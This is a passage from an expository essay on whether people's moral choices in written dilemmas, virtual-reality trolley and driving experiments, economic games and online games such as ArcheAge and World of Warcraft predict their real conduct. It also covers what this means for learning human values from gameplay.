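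Bénabou and colleagues also gave their 593 participants other tasks with real consequences. Choices in the trolley dilemma had a correlation of 0.16 with willingness to lie to another participant for a larger donation, and almost none with any of the ten other tasks. By contrast, people who gave more of their own money away in one task were also more generous or cooperative in several others. How much people will give up for others seems more consistent across tasks than whether they will harm one person to save several. If so, a player's readiness to share onions in a cooking game is more promising to learn than their answer to a trolley problem. But these results don't show whether generosity in play carries over to real stakes, because both sets of tasks had real stakes.

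### Level, ranking and direction

Sorted by the kind of agreement they tested, the experiments give a mixed picture.

| Experiment | Agreement in level | Agreement in ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Paying to prevent shocks, short description | No: people kept £1.53 when imagining and £12.52 when they thought it real | Not tested |
| Paying to prevent shocks, near-real version | Yes, in small groups | Not tested |
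| Shocks to mice | No: 34% refused in imagination and 16% in the laboratory | Unclear: odds ratio of 1.35 |
| Meals in Uganda | No: 9% of British participants refused in imagination and 20% in reality; 27% and 51% of Chinese participants | Not tested |
| Shocks to people | Not tested on the same dilemma | Modest |
| Lost bonuses | Not tested: the old dilemmas were about deaths | 13 points for utilitarian choices overall, 7 when both tracks had bags |
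| Tuberculosis treatment | Yes: about 25% refused in both | Not tested |

How people rank relative to one another seems to carry over only weakly from described to real harm. Their hypothetical answers did not reliably predict who would make which choice in any of these experiments, but the larger samples suggest that the answers have some predictive value. That could help an engineer choose between groups of demonstrators, though much less between individuals.

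The results on how real stakes change average behavior are harder to use because they are inconsistent. Real stakes made people more selfish in the shock task and more utilitarian in the experiment with mice. Virtual versions of the dilemmas also tend to make people more utilitarian. Real stakes made people less utilitarian in the experiment with Ugandan meals and made no difference in the one with tuberculosis patients.

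FeldmanHall and colleagues explain the selfishness by arguing that the rule against hurting people keeps much of its force in a description, while imaginary money tempts people much less than real money. This explanation doesn't apply to the mouse experiment, because nobody could earn anything by shocking a mouse. In Medical Xpress' *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations* (2018), Bostyn suggests that people answering on paper can pick the most socially acceptable option because they won't have to live with the result. Participants who pressed the real button often seemed apologetic afterwards, which fits this suggestion. Colman and colleagues explain both results by proposing that people in a calm state underestimate how strongly they will feel in the actual situation, which predicts a gap between imagined and real choices but not its direction.

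Discounting the gain as well as the harm in the noisy-choice model shows how one cause can push choices in opposite directions. So far the model has discounted only the harm, by *s*, but in a description the gain is imaginary too, so it gets its own discount, *t*. The person then tends to accept the harm if *tg* is greater than *sw*, where *g* is the gain and *w* is the weight of real harm.

Suppose someone values a pound at 10 and sparing a stranger one shock at 8. With real stakes, this person would keep the pound. If the money keeps a tenth of its weight in a description (*t* = 0.1) and the shock keeps half (*s* = 0.5), their values fall to 1 and 4. The person then says they would give up the pound, which makes them look kinder than they are. In a driving game, *t* is 1 because the time saved is real, but *s* may be very small. If so, players look more callous than they are.

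In the mouse experiment, both options involve the same kind of harm, so the discount can't change which harm is larger. But students may also be reluctant to press the button because they would feel guilty or look cruel. Suppose a shock to one mouse has a weight of 1 and this reluctance has a weight of 2. A real press prevents a net four shocks, and 4 is greater than 2, so the student presses. On paper, if the shocks keep a quarter of their weight and the reluctance stays the same, the benefit falls to 1 and the student refuses. The Ugandan result would require the reluctance to take away a child's meal to grow more than the wish to save five others when the stakes are real. None of the experiments measured these quantities separately, so this is only one possible account.

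If something like this is right, an engineer can't correct for imaginary harm without knowing how much weight each side of the choice loses when the stakes are imaginary. Multiplying the weight on harm by ten might make a model of the player at the square more realistic, but it would make a model of the people who read about the shocks less so. Those people already claimed to care far more about the stranger than people in the laboratory turned out to.

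## Moral dilemmas and emergencies in virtual reality

Experimenters can't let a stranger die to study how a participant responds, but they can simulate the stranger, the track and the train in virtual reality and have the participant act with a joystick. In *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, Pucci and Gagliardi (2025) reviewed 29 papers on this approach and found that people generally make more utilitarian choices in virtual reality than on paper. These experiments resemble video games more than written dilemmas do, because the participant acts and the victims are simulated. If virtual choices are closer to real ones than written answers are, recorded gameplay may be better evidence of motives than the experiments with descriptions suggest.

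### Immersion and presence

Immersion is how much the equipment replaces what a person would otherwise see and hear. A headset that fills the field of view and shifts the picture as the head turns is more immersive than a monitor. Presence is the resulting feeling of being in the place shown.

Patil, Cogoni and colleagues (2014), in *Affective basis of judgment-behavior discrepancy in virtual experiences of moral dilemmas*, argue that people reading a written dilemma imagine the scene in little detail and miss much of what would influence them if they were there. In virtual reality, participants see and hear the scene, have only until the train arrives to decide, and must act instead of predicting what they would do. Navarrete, McDonald and colleagues (2012), in *Virtual morality*, ran one of the first of these experiments. They called the method a small step towards linking moral judgement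 with moral behaviour, and noted that real acts have greater legal, reputational, physical and emotional consequences.

Researchers usually measure presence with a questionnaire after the session. Schöne, Kisker and colleagues (2023) point out in *The reality of virtual reality* that such questionnaires can compare one virtual environment with another but can't show how close either is to reality. They therefore compared people's bodily reactions. A fire truck lifted 25 people 33 metres in its basket. Another 24 people stood in a replica of the basket, with a fan for wind and an unsteady floor, and watched a recording of the ride in a headset. A third group of 25 watched the recording on a large flat screen.

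Brain activity linked to alertness and anxiety was nearly the same in the real and virtual rides, as was the variation in people's heartbeats. Both rides differed from the flat screen. Brain activity linked to touch differed among all three.

So a headset can produce much of the alarm a real height does. But the participants had nothing to decide, and the real ride was safe, with a firefighter standing next to them. Fear of heights is also largely involuntary, and a person can feel it while knowing there is no drop. Choosing to run someone over, by contrast, may depend on whether the person making the choice believes anyone will get hurt.

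### Trolleys and footbridges

Navarrete and colleagues put 293 people into a virtual version of the trolley problem. Some could save five people by throwing a switch that sent the trolley toward one person, and 90.5% did. For others, the trolley was already heading for the one person, so they could save the five by leaving the switch alone, and 88.5% did. Navarrete and colleagues did not test a written version, but they found about the same rates in earlier surveys of other people.

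Patil and colleagues gave the same 40 people written and virtual versions of the dilemmas, on average 102 days apart. The virtual version ran on an ordinary monitor, not a headset. After each virtual decision, participants watched the train run people over and saw the bodies on the track. On average, people made the utilitarian choice in 95% of the virtual dilemmas and 76% of the written ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite because, according to a leading theory, strong emotion makes people less willing to sacrifice anyone.

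The gap was larger among people who read the dilemmas first. Those who started with the virtual version tended to give written answers that matched their virtual choices. They may have learned something about their own views from the virtual experience, or they may just have wanted to be consistent.

The largest gaps come from the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man in front of it. Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) ran it twice in *Virtual Morality*, first with 40 people, mostly students, then with 60 members of the public. Half of each sample wore a headset and could push the man with a joystick, while the other half read the dilemma.

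| Experiment | Dilemma | Utilitarian in virtual reality | Utilitarian in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues | Four like the trolley problem | 95% | 76% |
| Francis and colleagues, students | Footbridge | 70% | 20% found it acceptable, 10% would do it |
| Francis and colleagues, public | Footbridge | 63% | 10% found it acceptable, 10% would do it |
| *Simulating Moral Actions* | Footbridge, with a robotic handle | 54% | 41% |
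| A later experiment with 107 people | Footbridge | 43% | 31% |
| A later experiment with 82 people | Footbridge, pushing by hand | 53% | 18% |
| A later experiment with 60 people | Trolley problem | 82% | 77% |

The last four rows come from Pucci and Gagliardi's review. *Simulating Moral Actions* used a device that let participants feel themselves pushing, and found a gap of only 13 points. The experiment with 107 people found a 12-point gap, which could be due to chance if the two groups were about the same size.

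Some of these gaps might arise because the virtual version records a choice and the written version records a judgement. People sometimes do what they consider wrong, so someone might push the man and still call pushing unacceptable. Patil and colleagues treat their participants' written answers as judgements. They also cite a 2013 study by Tassy and colleagues in which people gave more utilitarian answers to "Would you do it?" than to "Is it acceptable?". Part of the 19-point gap may therefore come from this difference, but the experiment can't show how much. The same problem affects Navarrete and colleagues' comparison with older surveys.

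Francis and colleagues asked readers both whether pushing the man was acceptable and whether they would do it. Among the students, fewer readers said they would push him than said it was acceptable, though chance could explain the difference. Among the public, the two figures were equal. The wording of the question therefore explains none of the gap between what readers said and what people did in virtual reality. Across both samples, 33 of 50 people pushed the virtual man, while 5 of 50 readers said they would. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 40 to 72 percentage points.

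The joystick doesn't explain the difference between the virtual and written results. Francis and colleagues had another 40 people answer written dilemmas with either a joystick or a keyboard, and the device made no difference to their answers. But in the virtual version, a voice told participants that they could save the people by pushing the man, that if they were going to do it, they should do it now, and that the choice was theirs. Participants in the written version read the footbridge dilemma mixed in with nine others, and nobody urged them to hurry, although they too had ten seconds to answer each question. Some of the participants who pushed may have been following what sounded like an instruction.

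### Why people push more often in a headset

Patil and colleagues explain their result using psychologist Fiery Cushman's theory that people value acts and outcomes separately. Pushing a man feels bad in itself, and five deaths are a bad outcome. Virtual reality shows the five people, so the outcome should count for more. Francis and colleagues give the same explanation. A follow-up to the later experiment with 82 people, which Pucci and Gagliardi describe, tested this by making the five deaths easier to see and hear. About 64% of the follow-up's 36 participants pushed, compared with 53% before, but the change wasn't significant.

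Participants in the 107-person experiment also gave reasons for their choices. Those who wore the headset more often mentioned the people in the dilemma, while those who read the dilemma more often mentioned consequences for themselves. This fits the account that people weigh the harm they would prevent against their reluctance to act, which could also explain the experiment with mice.

Virtual reality could change either side of that balance. It might make the five lives seem more real, bringing people's choices closer to what they would really do. Or it might make pushing easier, because nobody faces a trial or a grieving family for pushing a virtual man. Suppose one life counts as 1, so pushing the man saves a net 4. Dora's reluctance to push a real man counts as 3, and Emil's counts as 6.

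| | Dora: lives against reluctance | Emil: lives against reluctance |
|---|---|---|
| On paper | 1 against 3, refuses | 2 against 3, refuses |
| In a headset | 3.6 against 3, pushes | 2 against 1.5, pushes |
| In reality | 4 against 3, pushes | 4 against 6, refuses |

Dora gives the lives less weight on paper than she would in reality, and the headset restores most of the difference. Emil gives them half their real weight in both versions, but his reluctance to push drops further in the headset than on paper. Both refuse on paper and push in the headset, so an experimenter would get identical data from them. In reality, though, Dora would push, as she does in the headset, and Emil would refuse, as he does on paper.

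The evidence doesn't settle which of them is more typical. Among Francis and colleagues' student participants, heart rates rose by about 5 beats a minute during the virtual dilemma and fell by about 4 when they pushed an object in a virtual control task. The dilemma clearly affected them, though an approaching train and people shouting for help might have a similar effect even in a film. How much participants played video games didn't predict whether they pushed in the dilemma. Francis and colleagues take this as a hint that participants weren't treating it as a game, but with only 20 or 30 people in each headset group, the study could easily have missed a relation.

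The review also covers an experiment on torture that fits Emil's case better. Participants had to decide how to interrogate a terrorist who had planted bombs. Those in virtual reality chose more physical tactics, while those who read a description chose more psychological ones. Someone who tortures a virtual prisoner may care more about the bombs' victims, or may just find it easy to hurt a computer-generated figure.

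Pucci and Gagliardi also report criticism that the virtual dilemmas aren't very realistic. Participants find themselves beside a railway without knowing why they are there. In Patil and colleagues' version, participants looked down on the tracks from above, and when the train killed some of the virtual people, the others stood still. Participants then moved straight on to the next scene. The critics compared this to a video game. The resemblance is a reason to doubt that the dilemmas capture real conduct, but it also makes them more relevant to recorded gameplay.

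### Choosing whom to hit

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) studied how people choose when a crash is unavoidable, so that self-driving cars could choose in a similar way. They put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car that couldn't brake. Obstacles appeared in one or both of the two lanes, and the driver had either one or four seconds to pick a lane using the arrow keys. The 17 kinds of obstacle included objects, animals, people and groups.

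The researchers then gave each obstacle a single number, its "value of life". In their model, the log-odds of sparing one obstacle over another depend on the difference between their values, apart from small corrections for the lanes. With four seconds to decide, a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12, a difference of 0.64, which gives the boy a 65.5% chance of being spared over the man. This is a noisy-choice model like the one for the player at the square. It predicted about 92% of choices when drivers had four seconds and 81% when they had one.

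An even simpler model, with one value for each category of obstacle, did about as well. The experiment therefore provides much stronger evidence for ranking people above animals and animals above objects than for ranking people by age.

In theory, a ranking like this should transfer to real life better than most motives inferred from play, because both harms are imaginary, whereas the player at the square weighs a real gain against an imaginary injury. If drivers discount both harms equally, the order of the values stays the same. Only the differences between them shrink, which makes choices look less consistent than they would be with real victims.

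Time pressure had a similar effect. With one second to decide, the range of values fell by half, which could suggest that drivers cared half as much about what they hit. But they also made more mistakes. When one lane was empty, they hit the obstacle in the other lane 2.8% of the time with four seconds to decide and 12% with one. Sütfeld and colleagues say they can't tell whether the drivers' decisions were less clear-cut or these errors explain the whole change.

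Another experiment in Pucci and Gagliardi's review shows how badly such errors can mislead. It gave 32 drivers two seconds to react in poor visibility. When they had to hit either five pedestrians or one, only 43% spared the five. This is weak evidence that the drivers were indifferent to numbers, because only 62.5% avoided the five even when the other lane was empty. An IRL method that assumed these drivers could steer where they wanted would conclude that many of them cared little about pedestrians.

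Faulhaber and colleagues (2019), whose study the review also covers, had 189 people drive through similar dilemmas. The drivers usually saved the larger group and the younger person, even if that meant driving onto the pavement. The researchers suggested that self-driving cars could have a utilitarian setting.

The headset probably matters little for these choices. One project in the review compared text with realistic scenes, and monitors with headsets, in two experiments with a total of 178 people. The format made little difference to whom people spared. Pucci and Gagliardi see this as support for applying the results of ordinary surveys to more natural settings. But neither the surveys nor the headset experiments involved a real victim, so both could be wrong in the same way, and their agreement is weak evidence of what people would do on a real road.

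Format may matter more when people judge ordinary driving. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, showed people everyday traffic situations as text or video and asked how acceptable the driver's behaviour was. The format changed how much people's judgements depended on the driver's character, whether the driver broke a rule and whether there was a collision, though not in a consistent direction.

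Cecchini and colleagues want self-driving cars to follow common moral judgements so that the public will trust them. Engineers therefore need to know what people think a car should do, which may differ from what a frightened driver does. Sütfeld and colleagues argue that a car's algorithm may be preferable to a human with one second to react. This makes the lack of real stakes less of a problem, since a calm person at a computer may be better placed to say what a car should do. But it also weakens the case for using a headset, whose main supposed advantage is capturing behaviour instead of opinions.

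### Drivers who sacrifice themselves

Some of the virtual drivers could save pedestrians only by killing themselves. In one experiment that Pucci and Gagliardi describe, 70% were willing to sacrifice themselves when there were five to seven pedestrians. In another, people refused to kill others in slightly more than half of the scenarios, even though they knew their own character would die. In a third, with only 15 participants, nobody sacrificed themselves.

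None of these people risked anything. Someone who drives off a virtual cliff is unharmed and may be pleased to have done the noble thing. In the experiment on paying to prevent electric shocks, people were far more generous with imaginary money than with real money, and they may be just as willing to give up an imaginary life. Sütfeld and colleagues left self-sacrifice out of their experiment. They cite a survey by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) in which most people preferred self-driving cars that minimise deaths, at least as long as they themselves weren't sacrificed.

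Participants give the virtual danger at least some weight. In four experiments in the review, people decided whether their self-driving car should swerve into a wall to protect five pedestrians. They chose to swerve less often as the stated risk to the driver rose and more often as the risk to the pedestrians rose, as people who care about both should. These choices don't show how much risk they would accept in a real car, which an engineer would need to know to program one.

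### The same emergency in a hall and in a headset

A few researchers have tested virtual reality by staging the same emergency physically and virtually. Shipman, Majumdar and colleagues staged a knife attack in a sports hall with 80 people, in groups of 5 to 11, and again in a virtual copy of the hall with 55 people, one at a time (*A quantitative comparison of virtual and physical experimental paradigms*, 2024). Participants expected to earn £40. An attacker then burst in, shouted that anyone he touched would leave with £5, and started chasing people.

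The other people in the virtual hall were computer-controlled, but the researchers tried to hide this by having each participant record an introduction and wave to the others, and by leading participants to expect to meet them afterwards. Participants later rated their belief that the others were human at 5.2 out of 7 on average.

Anxiety and negative emotions were statistically equivalent in the two halls, but movement differed more. In both halls, participants were more likely to start moving when others had already moved, but this effect was stronger in virtual reality. Fitter people were more likely to move in the real hall but not in the virtual one, perhaps because virtual running only required swinging one's arms. Most surprisingly, women's odds of moving at a given moment in the real hall were about half of men's, after adjustment for other factors, but in the virtual hall they were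 more than twice as high as men's. Shipman and colleagues have no explanation for this difference.

They also modelled how fast and in which direction people moved, and found no significant difference between the halls in 27 of 56 comparisons. They conclude that virtual reality can produce data about as valid as data from physical experiments. That seems too generous, because finding no significant difference doesn't prove that two effects are equal. A planner who relied on the virtual hall would also get the difference between men and women backwards.

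The stakes were the same in both halls, £35 and no risk of injury. Shipman and colleagues therefore tested whether a headset can replace a physical hall. Even perfect agreement between the two would not show whether people run from an actor as they would from a murderer.

Shipman and colleagues also mention a study in which Arias and colleagues recreated a hotel room from the 1980 MGM Grand fire and compared participants' actions there with data from one of the fire's survivors. The actions were similar, but their frequencies differed. In the real fire, people's lives were at stake. But one survivor can't represent everyone in the hotel, least of all those who died, and what people do to save themselves is weak evidence of how they treat others.

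Other evacuation studies compared virtual reality with drills and field experiments, where nobody was in a real fire. Their results also vary with the equipment. In one study, people with headsets took about as long to start evacuating as people in the physical experiment and chose similar exits. People in a room with the scene projected on its walls behaved very differently.

Wiczorek and Protzak (2022) studied a more ordinary danger, crossing a road. In *Evaluation of an assistance system supporting older pedestrians' road crossing*, they tested a walking frame that detects the kerb and vibrates cuffs on the user's arms as a reminder to watch for traffic. The tests involved 23 people aged 65 or over in a virtual reality headset, and 26 on a real street. People turned their heads more with the system on in both settings, though the evidence from the street was marginal. In virtual reality,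 they also seemed to stop more often before crossing (2.2 times in 18 trials instead of 1.6, *p* = 0.07). On the street, the system made no difference to how long people took to approach the kerb.

People's opinions of the system differed too. About 70% of those in virtual reality agreed that it made traffic safer, while most of those on the street said they had noticed no advantage, possibly because Wiczorek and Protzak chose a very quiet street for safety. Few cars passed there, whereas cars crossed in half of the virtual trials. The physical test therefore put participants in very little danger, even though the cars were real.

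Researchers judge driving simulators by absolute validity (the same measurements in virtual and real settings) and relative validity (the same differences between conditions). By these standards, the anxiety scores in the two halls come close to absolute validity, the head turns of the older pedestrians have some relative validity, and the difference between men and women in the knife attack has neither.

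Klüver and colleagues put driving simulators to a more demanding test by comparing Daimler's with a real car, in which a mistake could injure someone. But the tasks measured how well people could drive while using a dashboard system, so the simulators' relative validity is evidence that skill and attention transfer. It doesn't show whether a driver who would hit a virtual bystander to save ten seconds would also hit a real one.

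### Seeing a victim and believing in one

Virtual reality adds a deadline, a view of the scene and a physical act to a written dilemma. Unlike a questionnaire, it can therefore show whether people notice a danger, react in time and steer where they mean to. For example, a driver who hits five people when the next lane is empty may have reacted too late or steered badly rather than chosen to hit them.

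Virtual reality may also make victims seem more real, but that alone doesn't show how people would treat actual victims. Suppose the player at the square, whose 73% hit rate implied that *sw* = 0.5, puts on a headset and the rate falls to 50%. If nothing else has changed, *sw* is now 1, so the headset has doubled *s*, which measures how real the harm seems. But *s* could have risen from 0.5 to 1 or from 0.05 to 0.1. In the first case, *w*, the weight on real harm, is 1 and the player would hit a real person half the time. In the second, *w* is 10 and the player would almost never do it. Better headsets would let the engineer measure *sw* at more levels of realism, but those measurements wouldn't show how far *s* still is from its value for real harm.

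Ethics also limits how convincing a virtual victim can be. Pucci and Gagliardi discuss some philosophers who argue that if it would be wrong to put someone through an experience in reality, it is also wrong to do so in a simulation that feels real. By this principle, a virtual footbridge dilemma is acceptable only if participants don't fully experience it as killing a man, which rules out the versions from which researchers would learn the most about real killing.

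Smaller real harms are easier to include. Pucci and Gagliardi suggest that virtual victims in future experiments could represent real people taking part at the same time. If hitting a victim cost that person a bonus, researchers could keep the headset and scene the same and change only whether the loss was real. This would measure how people discount a financial loss of a few pounds to a stranger, but not how they discount a death.

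## Conduct inside games compared with conduct outside them

Virtual reality can make a victim look more convincing, but it doesn't show how players behave outside the game. Some researchers have therefore compared what people did in a game with what they did, or said they did, in ordinary life. Most of these studies test whether people rank similarly in both settings, for example whether the more generous players are also more generous in ordinary life.

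### Generous players and generous people

Economists study generosity with simple games. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to take what is left. In the trust game, the first player can send money, which the experimenter triples, and the second decides how much to return. In the public goods game, players choose how much to put into a pot that the experimenter enlarges and shares out equally. The money is usually real, so imaginary stakes can't explain a weak link between behavior in these games and in ordinary life.

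For *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) brought 363 people to the London School of Economics three times in one week. On the second day, they played seven games, one of which paid out. On the third, each collected £30 in notes and coins, left the laboratory and met an assistant, who asked some of them to carry boxes or lend a phone, and others to give money to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research.

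The researchers calculated 48 correlations between decisions in the games and responses to the assistant. A correlation is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. Only one of the 48 was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. Decisions in the games were also only weakly related to how often people said they had helped others in the past, with no significant correlation above 0.2. Yet most of the decisions within the games correlated with each other, in six cases above 0.4. People were fairly consistent within the games, but that consistency did not seem to extend beyond them.

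The experiment was better at ruling out strong links than weak ones. Each participant met the assistant in only one situation, which left between 44 and 73 people per situation. With 50 people, a true correlation of 0.5 would almost certainly have reached significance, but one of 0.14 would have had only about a one-in-six chance. The request to carry boxes was a particularly poor test because 88% of people agreed to it.

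The published version of *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) added a meta-analysis of earlier research. The average correlation between behaviour in games and in the field was 0.14, and 39.7% of the correlations were statistically significant. At that average, behaviour in a game accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's behaviour outside it. The true figure may be lower, because researchers are more likely to publish a link than the lack of one.

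It is also unclear which real behaviour these games should predict. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals and found that 34 named at least one real setting, ranging from charity and taxation to couples' finances and tattoos. Without an agreed list of settings, a researcher can dismiss a failed prediction as irrelevant and find an analogy to justify a successful one. Engineers who train a machine on gameplay have less freedom to do this, because they know which job the machine will do.

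### Noise or context?

One reply is that a single game and a single favour are both too noisy to reveal much about a person, since someone may refuse to lend a phone only because a bus is coming. *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) tracked people's daily helpful acts for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. The games predicted single acts poorly, but they predicted much better as the researchers combined more acts and rounds.

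The size of this effect depends on reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that isn't random error. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* cites research in which scores in economic games correlated at 0.57 to 0.63 when people played again six weeks later, and at 0.36 after 124 days. If one game had a reliability of 0.6 and one favour had a reliability of 0.2, an observed correlation of 0.14 between them would imply a true correlation of about 0.4. Averaging scores over seven games and 14 favours would raise the observed correlation to about 0.34.

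A driving game can record thousands of a player's decisions, which helps in estimating the player's average concern for others. That average may be a fair guide to how considerate the player is over a fortnight, but it helps less with deployment, because a delivery robot has to get each encounter right.

Another reply is that the games leave out too much of the real situation. In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) made the dictator game gradually more like a request for a charitable donation. Days after playing, participants collected €15 and walked through a university square where an assistant was raising money for a charity. About 100 people completed each of three experiments, and the first included two versions of the game.

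| What players did with about €5 | Correlation with donations in the square |
|---|---|
| Shared it with another participant | 0.21 |
| Shared it with a different charity | about 0.18 |
| Earned it by typing, then shared it with that charity | about 0.58 |
| Earned it, then met a collector with a bucket at the laboratory door | 0.65 |

Naming a charity as the recipient didn't bring giving in the game closer to giving outside it. People who gave nothing in the square had given the charity an average of €1.96 in the game when the money came from the experimenter. The match improved greatly when players had to work for the money first. Stakes may explain this, because losing five euros you have earned feels more like a loss than passing on five euros you have just received.

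The 0.65 is impressive, but by then the game closely resembled the real situation. Players met a woman with a bucket in the game and another one outside it a few days later. The added details did not help the game predict whether the same people would look at information about volunteering that the researchers emailed them weeks later. An engineer could probably build a game that predicts one kind of generosity well, but would have little reason to expect it to predict another.

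### Taking risks for points and taking risks with one's health

Tasks that measure risk-taking do even worse. For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin. Some were questionnaires about attitudes to risk, and others recorded how often people smoked, drank, gambled or took other risks. The rest were tasks, most with real money at stake. In one, players pump up a balloon on a screen, earning more with each pump but losing the money if it bursts.

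Frey and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.03 between the tasks and the real activities people reported. The questionnaires did better, at 0.13, though people may simply try to be consistent when answering two sets of questions about themselves. The tasks correlated only weakly even with each other (0.08), so participants' rankings from most to least daring on one task matched their rankings on another little better than chance. The balloon game was therefore a poor guide to who would take risks in another game, let alone outside games.

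Measurement noise is a less convincing explanation for the weak correlations here. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. Correlations between different kinds of measure were around 0.1 or lower. Tasks had a reliability of about 0.25, compared with 0.60 for reports of real activities. With those reliabilities, a perfect true correlation would still appear as about 0.39. An observed 0.1 therefore implies a true correlation of only about 0.26, and Frey and colleagues' 0.03 implies less than 0.1.

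People may also take risks for reasons other than a taste for risk. In *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026) surveyed 760 people and found that impulsivity, or acting without forethought, best predicted how often they reported taking risks. General liking for risk added little to the prediction once impulsivity and other traits were included. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, impulsivity belongs to the planner, not the reward function. If an impulsive player speeds through the square, an IRL method could wrongly infer that the player likes danger.

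### Moral choices in story games

Commercial video games offer richer situations than a balloon task. In *Detroit: Become Human*, a 2018 game about androids who rebel against their owners, players repeatedly decide whether to hurt or spare someone, and the moral option often doesn't benefit their character. In *Kill or Spare*, 101 people played four chapters with up to 13 moral decisions. The researchers described the character as moral to some players and as immoral to others, and gave a control group no such description. Players generally preferred the moral option.

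Players may be deciding as themselves when they make moral choices in a game. The University of Waterloo's *Real-Life Morals in Gaming* reports that Cayley MacArthur, Katja Rogers and Lennart Nacke asked players of one game to explain their choices and concluded that players bring their real morals into it. But players also chose differently depending on how connected they felt to the characters. In *Moral minds in gaming*, Holl and Melzer used records of players' choices in the same game and found that moral choices were more common under time pressure and in situations involving non-human characters.

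These results don't show that people who are kind in games are also kind outside them. Players lose nothing outside the game by sparing an android, and people who read about electric shocks were much kinder than people who had real money to lose. People may also prefer to tell researchers that they chose on principle. But the results do show that players don't treat every imaginary victim as a mere obstacle. Harming an android whose story the player has followed for an hour probably seems more real than harming a nameless bystander in a square. An engineer therefore couldn't estimate *s* in the noisy-choice model once and use it for every game.

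Players' habits also differ when the character and the rules are the same. *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (Sharma, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) studied *Bleeding Edge*, in which two teams of four fight over power cells. It examined 123 people who had each played the same character at least three times. All of them fled more readily than they attacked, but some were much more inclined to fight than others, and their scores didn't explain the difference. A player may flee out of caution, though, or because they are bad at fighting.

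Personality explains some of these habits. In *Introverted Elves & Conscientious Gnomes*, Yee, Ducheneaut and colleagues (2011) matched questionnaires from 1,040 *World of Warcraft* players with four months of their game records. Extraverts, for example, preferred group activities to solo ones, which is evidence that a taste for company carries over into play. The finding is less helpful for understanding harmful behavior, because people who play together online have real company, but killing a character doesn't kill a person.

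### When an online world ends or falls ill

Games differ from life in many ways besides their stakes, but during the test of the online game *ArcheAge*, almost only the stakes changed. Players knew that the company would delete all their characters when the test ended, so nothing they did in the last days could have lasting consequences in the game. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) analysed 270 million records of the players' actions.

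A few outliers became more likely to kill other players, but most people's conduct towards others didn't visibly change. Players did give up on self-improvement, completing far fewer quests and no longer raising their characters' levels.

Players' behaviour in the last days suggests that they valued levels mainly for what they could do with them later, though an engineer who had watched only the earlier weeks might have inferred that they valued levels for their own sake. Their reward function needn't have changed, since a shorter future is enough to make investment pointless. The same explanation doesn't work for their restraint towards each other. If fear of retaliation had been the main thing holding players back, more of them should have turned on their neighbours once there was no time left to retaliate.

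Kang and colleagues treat the deletion as a stand-in for an extreme real situation, and their title refers to the end of the world. That comparison goes too far, because the deletion reduced the stakes from small to almost nothing, whereas a real catastrophe would raise them enormously. The players were going to lose only a character, and their lives outside the game would continue.

A virtual epidemic raised the same problem. In September 2005, the makers of *World of Warcraft* added a monster that infected its attackers with "Corrupted Blood", a disease that drained health and spread to anyone nearby. It was meant to stay in one dungeon, but players' pets carried it into crowded cities, where it killed weaker characters within seconds. Some players tried to heal others, some fled, some spread the disease on purpose, and some came to look.

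The epidemiologists Eric Lofgren and Nina Fefferman argued in *The untapped potential of virtual game worlds to shed light on real world epidemics* (2007) that outbreaks in games could help scientists study how people react to disease. Ordinary epidemic models have to assume how people will behave, and few had accounted for people who visit an outbreak out of curiosity. Lofgren and Fefferman acknowledged that dead characters, unlike dead people, come back within minutes, but they pointed out that players put a lot of time into their characters and seemed to take the threat seriously.

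Both sides have a point, because they want to use the game for different purposes. Corrupted Blood can suggest kinds of behaviour that a model might otherwise omit, but it is a poor source for how common each kind is, which a model needs to forecast an epidemic. For example, we should expect the share of sightseers to differ outside the game, where satisfying their curiosity could kill them.

### Finding the way

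Ability transfers more readily. In the mobile game *Sea Hero Quest*, players study a map and then steer a boat to a series of checkpoints from memory. *Virtual navigation tested on a mobile app is predictive of real-world wayfinding navigation performance* (Coutrot et al., 2019) compared 49 people's performance in the game with their performance on similar tasks in the streets of London and Paris. People who found their way well in the game also tended to do so in the street, and the link was stronger for harder levels. Familiarity with video games didn't explain the link.

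Even here, the agreement was incomplete. Men did better than women in both settings, but the gap was 0.89 standard deviations in the game and 0.59 in the street. A prediction of the street gap based on the game would have been too high by about half.

The result may be better for navigation partly because players need their own sense of direction to finish the level, even if they don't think of the boat as real. But someone who would never hurt a real person has no need to hold back from hurting a drawn character.

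### What separates play from life

When a game permits people to break ordinary rules, their actions usually reveal little about their motives. A player who hits an opponent in *Bleeding Edge* is doing what everyone signed up for, so the blow is not evidence of whether the player would hit a colleague. The end of *ArcheAge* suggests that permission rarely makes people cruel, since most players didn't turn on each other when the lasting penalties disappeared. The few who did may have been acting on a motive they already had, or they may just have been bored.

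Role-play can give players a motive to act as their character would. Someone playing a gangster may rob a bank because a gangster would, and an inverse reinforcement learning method would attribute the gangster's greed to the player. Evidence from *Detroit: Become Human* suggests this happens less than one might fear, as players generally chose the moral option even though the researchers had described some of their characters as immoral. But those players had played their characters for under an hour, and people who have spent years playing a villain with friends may stay in character more strictly.

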